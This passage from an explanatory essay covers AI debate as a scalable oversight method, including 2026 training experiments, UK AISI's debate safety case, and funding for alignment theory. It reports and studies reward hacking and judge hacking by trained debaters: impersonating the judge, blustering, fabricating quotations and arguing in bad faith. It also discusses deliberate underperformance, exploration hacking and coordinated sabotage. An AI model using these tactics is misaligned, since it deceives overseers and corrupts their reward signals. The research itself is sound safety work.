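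Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made no measurable difference to how often Alice was right. This is a problem for the 2018 proposal, which depends on both sides improving together. If the result holds generally, developers could train Alice against a fixed critic and skip self-play. Arcadia Alignment did not draw this conclusion, because the estimates became noisier as the critic's selection became stricter, and a fixed critic might fail once Alice had trained against it for longer. The method also can't find behaviour that the model would almost never produce by itself, such as a trick that fools the judge on every question.

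### Critics that learn to bluster

Full reinforcement learning can discover such tricks. Wells and others used it to train debaters in 2026, and according to Carro and colleagues, the debaters became more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also learned to hack the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Alice's solutions to competition problems improved more than when she trained against the judge without an opponent, but less than when the reward was based on the true answers.

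Bob learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language whether or not he had found a mistake. In the longer version of the debate, he first agreed that the solution was correct, then declared it wrong in his final turn, when Alice could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge slowed this down but didn't stop it.

Alice kept improving while the judge got worse, probably because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between their scores matter. For example, if Bob's bluster cuts the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 50% to 10%, the judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still score higher on average than wrong ones. The experiment used one run per protocol, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

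### Debate against a frozen judge

The most thorough test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace human ratings. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is given, and judge hacking is one form of it.

The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to debate problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The debater started out slightly worse but soon overtook it.

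Each debate ran as follows:

1. Alice works through the problem privately, then writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, also thinks privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

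The researchers compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes without Bob, and with training her on the true answers. In the other runs, they used the true answers only for measurement.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge who has read Bob's critique | 74.7% | Holds up |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

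Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the judge's reward and a perfect one:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%.$$

The gain of two percentage points is small and is based on three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

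The results after the peak matter more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, so stopping late did little harm.

The judge's reliability followed the same pattern, falling steadily when Alice trained alone and staying stable for much longer under debate. The researchers measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, this coefficient gives a low score to a judge who accepts everything.

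In the transcripts where Alice had no opponent, she fooled the judge by inserting comments written as if by the judge or Bob, using an authoritative tone, and declaring problems flawed. She used this impersonation in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Against Bob, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she did not impersonate anyone late in training.

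### Rounds, weaker judges and disobedient debaters

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Alice hacked this weaker judge sooner. A critique from Bob slowed the decline, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With both, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

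This is some of the best evidence so far that extra rounds are useful. It differs from the 2018 prediction, though, because the extra round made up for a worse judge and the problems were no harder than before. The rebuttals weren't especially thoughtful. Alice used capital letters and accused Bob of misconduct, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without rebuttals.

Training also overcame instructions to misbehave. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, and sometimes failed to hide it. She later ignored the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is a mild test. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) made small models deliberately underperform on health questions, partly by training them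 to do so. Weaker judges slowed the models' recovery in one experiment. In another, longer debates slowed it, mainly because what the debaters learned on other topics stopped carrying over to health. An extra round of debate can therefore protect a weak judge but also make some bad habits harder to remove.

### Why Bob needs a word limit

All of the main results depend on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and Bob won almost every debate. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

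A likely reason is that Alice's rewards no longer provided a useful training signal. If the judge accepts a solution only 1% of the time, all eight votes go against it in 92% of debates, so correct and wrong solutions usually both receive zero reward.

Bob's advantage comes from moving second. He can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that holds up against any critique. Irving and colleagues foresaw that speaking order might matter and suggested several remedies, such as having both debaters speak at once or giving one side extra points, as Go players do. Limiting Bob to 150 words is a cruder handicap. The original design also used short statements, but debaters had many rounds to narrow a dispute. Here Bob usually gets one turn, which may be too short to explain a subtle error.

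The limit also doesn't make Bob honest. In most runs, the researchers told him to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because conceding lost him votes. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He made up quotations in front of the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

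Another test suggests why debaters turn to bluster. The researchers stopped training Alice and rewarded Bob using the true answers. Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when he was rewarded for that, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too hard to persuade. In either case, the judge limited what debate could achieve.

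### Comparing the two mathematics experiments

Wells et al. found that debate training made the judge less reliable, but Kenton et al. found that the judge stayed reliable. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

| | Wells and others | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
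| Room for the debater to improve | Little, until the researchers limited its reasoning | Considerable |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) | Any length |
| Visible critique | Up to 768 tokens | At most 150 words |
| Last word | Bob | Bob, or Alice when she has a rebuttal |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the third row. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems in the easier set, and they think this is why Wells and others artificially restricted its reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model had no such restriction and had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

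The length of the critiques seems at least as important. When Kenton and colleagues let Bob write as much as he liked, he dominated the game in their experiment too, despite the stronger models and harder problems. This is still a guess, because nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Without a tight limit on length, Alice's accuracy collapsed in one experiment but rose in the other. Wells and others trained for only about 100 steps, so their runs may have ended before a collapse could begin.

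The experimental results also conflict with Arcadia Alignment's position on whether Bob has to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that critics they had not trained did no better than no critic. Selecting the best of ten solutions probably puts too little pressure on a fixed critic to reveal its weaknesses, but a long training run gives Alice time to find them.

### What training found at equilibrium

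The fourth prediction from 2018 was that self-play settles into a stable, honest equilibrium. The prediction of stability held up fairly well at DeepMind, where researchers had Alice play against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of Alice. Bob stopped improving after roughly a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%, and neither cycled between honesty and relapse as Irving and colleagues had feared. This doesn't prove that they reached an equilibrium, since a very different opponent might still have beaten them. Guan and Hou, who used the prover-estimator rules and much smaller models, found no such progress.

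The part about honesty failed for Bob, but unlike the debaters in the 2018 game, he couldn't choose his side. In both mathematics experiments, Bob received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's solution, even if it was correct. The experiments used this design because when Wells and others let both debaters propose solutions, the two often proposed nearly the same one and then argued about trivial details.

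Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest Bob because, after training, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who has to make the strongest case regardless of the facts. This is a reasonable way to train Alice, but it aims for much less than was predicted in 2018. Because the same network plays both Alice and Bob, it also leaves developers with a model that has practised misleading a judge.

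The fifth prediction, that debate reduces capability only slightly, looks better. Alice's peak accuracy was 2.6 percentage points below what training on the true answers achieved. This gap is much smaller than the legibility tax in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments, though the models and problems were different. When no answer key exists, the relevant comparison is with training on the judge alone, and debate did better than that. Debate required more computation, as Irving and colleagues had expected. Half of the training went into Bob, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable.

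### Why mathematics is a favourable test

A mathematics problem has one right answer, which gives Bob a definite basis for an objection. When the task is to summarise a long document or choose a research plan, a persuasive but empty objection may be much harder to tell from a sound one. But the mathematics task also made judging harder than necessary, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer. Even after Bob had exposed a real mistake, the judge might still have to solve the problem.

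The researchers never used the answer key to reward Alice in the debate runs, but they did use it to detect when Bob was hacking the judge, and they adjusted the game until he stopped. On a task without known answers, a developer would notice if Bob won nearly every debate, but probably not if he won slightly too often. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model's verdicts in place of the truth when testing such tasks. That would work while the models in training are weaker than the best available model, which isn't the case at the frontier.

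Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. With fewer problems, training on true answers carried over to new problems much less well, but the ability to win over the judge suffered less. They suggest that different problems need different mathematical skills, whereas a trick that exploits the judge can work on all of them. If so, a few tasks where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model habits that it uses everywhere else.

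## How the framing directed research agendas and funding

In the eight years between the first debate paper and DeepMind's training experiment, a few researchers took the paper's ideas from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, then to the British government, and in 2026 to a nonprofit with a $160 million grant.

### From OpenAI to the British government

Irving told 80,000 Hours that when he joined OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already writing down alignment schemes in which language models would split up questions and reason in words. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which combined learned intuition with an explicit search through moves, gave the team "some emotional licence" to base alignment methods on this idea. The debate and amplification papers followed in 2018.

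In 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argued that researchers could test debate before models were good enough to debate by having people play all the roles, and that this required expertise in experiments with people. OpenAI said it planned to hire social scientists. Irving recruited Beth Barnes, who then ran debates about physics and found obfuscated arguments.

Irving next worked at DeepMind, where he co-wrote the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. According to his *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he left in December 2023 for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He started there as a research director the following April and later became chief scientist. He had expected to advise on policy and leave most technical safety research to the companies. He now calls that "a bad take", because the companies try only a narrow range of strategies and independent groups can try others.

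Christiano took a different approach. Obfuscated arguments had shown that a model may know something it can't justify in steps a person can follow. In 2021 his new organisation, ARC, posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows instead of what would convince a person. ARC then turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating the factors that determine it as unrelated until someone finds a connection.

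ARC hopes to estimate how often a neural network will do something dangerous, including things too rare to show up in testing. This is still complexity theory, but it has no debaters or human judge. The method would be similar to the way mathematicians estimate how often two primes are two apart, such as 11 and 13. About one number in 14 near a million is prime, so if primes were unrelated to each other, about one number in 190 would start such a pair. But both numbers have to be odd, which doubles the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to one in 127, and mathematicians' best estimate is about one in 145.

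### A safety case with holes in it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's alignment team, new in spring 2025, sketches such cases for methods that don't yet work and treats each gap as a research problem. In its May 2025 agenda, UK AISI said many of the gaps should make sense as problems in existing fields, so it could pay specialists who had never worked on alignment to solve them. It thought there were already enough problems to occupy ten times as many theorists.

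Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, described a middle course between testing and full proof. Theorists can prove that a training game rewards honesty once both players have found their best strategies, and experimenters can then look for evidence that they have. Tests alone can't cover every situation in advance, and a full proof that a particular model never writes unsafe code seems out of reach.

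The team's first full example was the debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which UK AISI published the same month. It concerns an AI system that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take people a week or two, and it sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. To call this setup safe, they would have to defend four claims.

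| Claim | Support offered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that capable enough players exist, and rewards that have levelled off | Evidence that the players aren't holding back, and that ordinary training can find this equilibrium |
| At equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases | A theorem about the debate protocol | Reliable human judgements and stable arguments |
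| The error rate stays that low in use | Debate training that continues during use | A substitute for situations in which one mistake is too many |
| That error rate can't cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions serious harm would take | Assurance that separate runs can't coordinate |

Debate has to make the second claim true. Nobody can compare the system's answers with the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with an imaginary procedure in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, but not that those answers are true. For instance, Alice's shifting use of "between 5 and 10" would fool judges who each see only one part of her argument. Cross-examination catches this trick, but the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which does not catch it.

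Theory is even less help with exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a good move so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would expose a type of lie he wants to keep telling. If he never raises it, he never earns a reward for it. The rewards level off, which looks like an equilibrium to the developers. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't holding back. They had several such ideas but no method they trusted. They also assumed that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium, but called this "mostly a hunch".

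The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the system takes in a single run. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions per run, of which 0.1%, or ten, are bad on average, and that sabotaging a research paper takes 50 bad actions. If errors were independent, a run would almost never contain 50 of them. But a system that chose when to misbehave could take 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others, with the same average. In the sketch, debates therefore evaluate every action and the system is retrained at short intervals, so that a burst of bad actions shouldn't last. Buhl and colleagues concluded that the overall argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

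### Problems for complexity theorists

UK AISI turned many of these gaps into a call for research proposals, *Computational Complexity Theory*. The call is part of the Alignment Project, an international fund that the Institute launched in July 2025. The call's first list has ten problems about debate, and nine of them mention prover-estimator debate, which Irving helped design.

The proof that a suitable estimator (Bob) exists uses an exponential-time algorithm. UK AISI suspects that this is unavoidable and asks for a proof, a counterexample, or natural assumptions under which Bob can be found in polynomial time.

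UK AISI wants a theorem for making fragile arguments in ordinary language stable, similar to the one for building reliable computers from unreliable parts. Engineers can build such computers by repeating the parts and taking majority votes, provided each part fails rarely enough. If three independent pieces of evidence are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of three such majorities is wrong about 0.2% of the time. A separate set of problems is about how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent.

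The current theorem doesn't cover questions that debate can't settle. For these, UK AISI would like a guarantee that the system at least gives its real best guess, which is a weaker requirement than being right. It proposes calling a system honest if no small computation can tell its correct reasoning from its incorrect reasoning much better than chance. Any remaining mistakes would then be ones the system couldn't easily have noticed.

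The call also includes ARC's problems about heuristic arguments. UK AISI explained that many questions concerned debate because its own teams and collaborators had worked on it, and that applicants shouldn't take the number of questions as a sign of debate's importance. This is fairly direct evidence of how the 2018 framing shaped the agenda, because UK AISI hired one of the people who created the framing and his team wrote the questions.

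### Where the money went

The Alignment Project began with more than £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed, and 60 won grants. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million each, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

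The grants were much more varied than the debate problems. UK AISI highlighted three of them:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, are studying incentives and what AI systems should remember or forget.
- The Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training algorithm whose results are easier to predict.

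Of the three projects, only LawZero's resembles an interactive proof. UK AISI chose them to show the range of its grants, so they aren't evidence of how much money went to complexity theory.

UK AISI said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but it now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The first round also helped to create a research group, Arcadia Alignment. Draganov and Robertson write in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* that the group started with their application to the fund, in which they promised to hire people to work with UK AISI's alignment team. The group has eight members in London, and its first study was the one that imitated debate training by selecting the best of many samples.

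In June 2026, Irving and two colleagues from the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, founded a nonprofit with four people from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Clark (2026) reported its launch as Sequent in *Import AI 461*. Two weeks later, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would become Resolution, because a software verification company was already called Sequent. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

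Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an initial $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The initial amount alone is about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million. But scalable oversight is only one of Resolution's research areas, alongside learning theory, models' personalities, and the philosophy and theory of agents. The grant shows that at least one large funder will pay for alignment theory on a new scale, but it doesn't show how much of the money will go to debate.

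### Who joined, and what waited

Several leading theorists have worked on or advised this research. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, granted $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and complexity theory, according to Good Ventures. According to UK AISI, the Alignment Project's advisers include the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs in 1985. Lincoln argued that provable guarantees are the right goal when a solution must withstand optimisation pressure.

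Goldwasser has also founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. They want to define safety properties precisely and then design systems that provably have them, as cryptographers do with security. Debate doesn't fully explain their interest, since UK AISI's call also cites papers by Goldwasser and others, from 2022 onwards, on the separate problem of backdoors hidden in AI models.

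These theorists brought a habit of treating impossibility results as achievements. Irving pointed out to 80,000 Hours that some of the most celebrated results about P versus NP prove that certain methods can't settle the question. UK AISI adopted one of these barriers, relativisation, as its rule for choosing protocols. Cryptographers have since proved how many questions a single-prover protocol must ask people and when oversight can't keep information secret. Before 2018, alignment researchers rarely had such exact statements of what won't work.

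It is harder to show what the framing delayed. Developers did not publish a debate training experiment with language models until 2023, five years after the proposal, and in 2026 Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* still noted that little public work used debate as a reward. A simpler explanation for much of the delay is that models in 2018 couldn't hold a debate and training runs are expensive. Still, UK AISI's 2025 list of open problems included checking that "the debate game actually works", finding out whether obfuscated arguments occur in AI debates, and deciding how people should judge, which the 2019 paper had already called for work on.

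The theorems may also have drawn attention away from how training reaches an equilibrium, which seems the most important question the complexity framing left out. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thought less about path dependence when he was at OpenAI, meaning that what a model learns early can determine where it ends up. Resolution now writes that debate is useless if its safe equilibria "cannot be reached by practical training".

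### The argument over theory

Irving's case for theory starts from the problem that nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system yet. Researchers can instead study the best current models, design small experiments that imitate a future problem, or write down a mathematical model of the future system. He thinks companies rely too heavily on studying current models. A Go program trained only against a weak opponent learns moves that work on that opponent and then loses to strong players. Someone with access to a strong player can see the problem and fix it, but once AI systems surpass their supervisors, there may be no stronger player to test them against.

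He also argues that mistakes about safety are harder to correct than mistakes about ability. If a new training method produces a weak model, developers eventually notice and try again. If it produces a dangerous superintelligence, they may not get another chance. In his hypothetical, each kind of failure happens 20% of the time, which would leave only a 33% chance of getting through five generations of models without a safety failure.

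RESI's founders defend studying something that doesn't exist by pointing to cryptography, whose modern form came from working out what any cipher could and couldn't do, not just from studying the ciphers of the time. Resolution adds a newer argument, that AI systems can speed up theory more safely than they can speed up experiments, because a proof is easier to check than a conclusion drawn from data. It cites recent AI results in mathematics but warns that choosing what to prove still takes human judgement.

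Decades of machine learning results support people who prefer experiments. Irving recalled disagreeing at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would generalise well as it grew. As a counterexample, Irving cites Sparrow, a chatbot his team at DeepMind trained to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When they also taught it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. A defender of Amodei's view could reply that Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards. Irving accepts that generalisation improves as models get better, and concedes that the companies "might be right".

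The best argument for the experimental side comes from the history of debate, where experiments rather than theorems revealed that debaters would use obfuscated arguments and that trained critics would bluster. Theorists have mostly explained such failures afterwards, although their work on obfuscated arguments led to a protocol that partly avoids such arguments. Resolution acknowledges that no theory nonprofit has yet changed how developers train the largest models, and that its own proofs will concern "toy" versions of real systems.

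A commenter on UK AISI's agenda didn't expect debate to work, but was glad that thinking about it had produced problems useful to other approaches. At a conference in August 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told Irving that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, and Irving strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Christiano, who heads ARC and is now on OpenAI's board, thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

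### What AI companies rely on in 2026

In the 80,000 Hours interview, which Reed recorded on 29 June 2026, Irving described the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a mixture of character training, close monitoring and some form of scalable oversight.

Character training tries to give a model good general dispositions. Anthropic mostly explains values to its models and adds a few fixed rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. Monitoring checks for bad behaviour as models work, and *Reflections on AISI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both deployed monitoring systems. Neither method needs debaters or a theorem about them. Character training depends on the kind of generalisation Irving distrusts, and monitoring comes from a separate field, AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are misaligned.

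The 2018 work has had the most influence on scalable oversight. Irving believes that companies have trained models on other models' critiques since about 2024, although he hasn't worked at one in that period and isn't certain. That would resemble OpenAI's 2022 research on critics, which explicitly built on debate. But he says the companies tune such methods by trial and error, without debate's protocols or proofs, which is consistent with the lack of any documented use of such a protocol in production. Google DeepMind has kept closest to the original idea. It discussed debate in its 2025 safety plan, employs Brown-Cohen, who led the work on prover-estimator debate, and ran the largest debate training experiment so far.

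Companies do use RLHF widely, but Christiano and his colleagues introduced it in 2017, before the debate paper and without its complexity theory. According to Irving, the companies used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but they still do hardly any. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project funds other people's research. In a British government announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that it complements the company's own alignment work.
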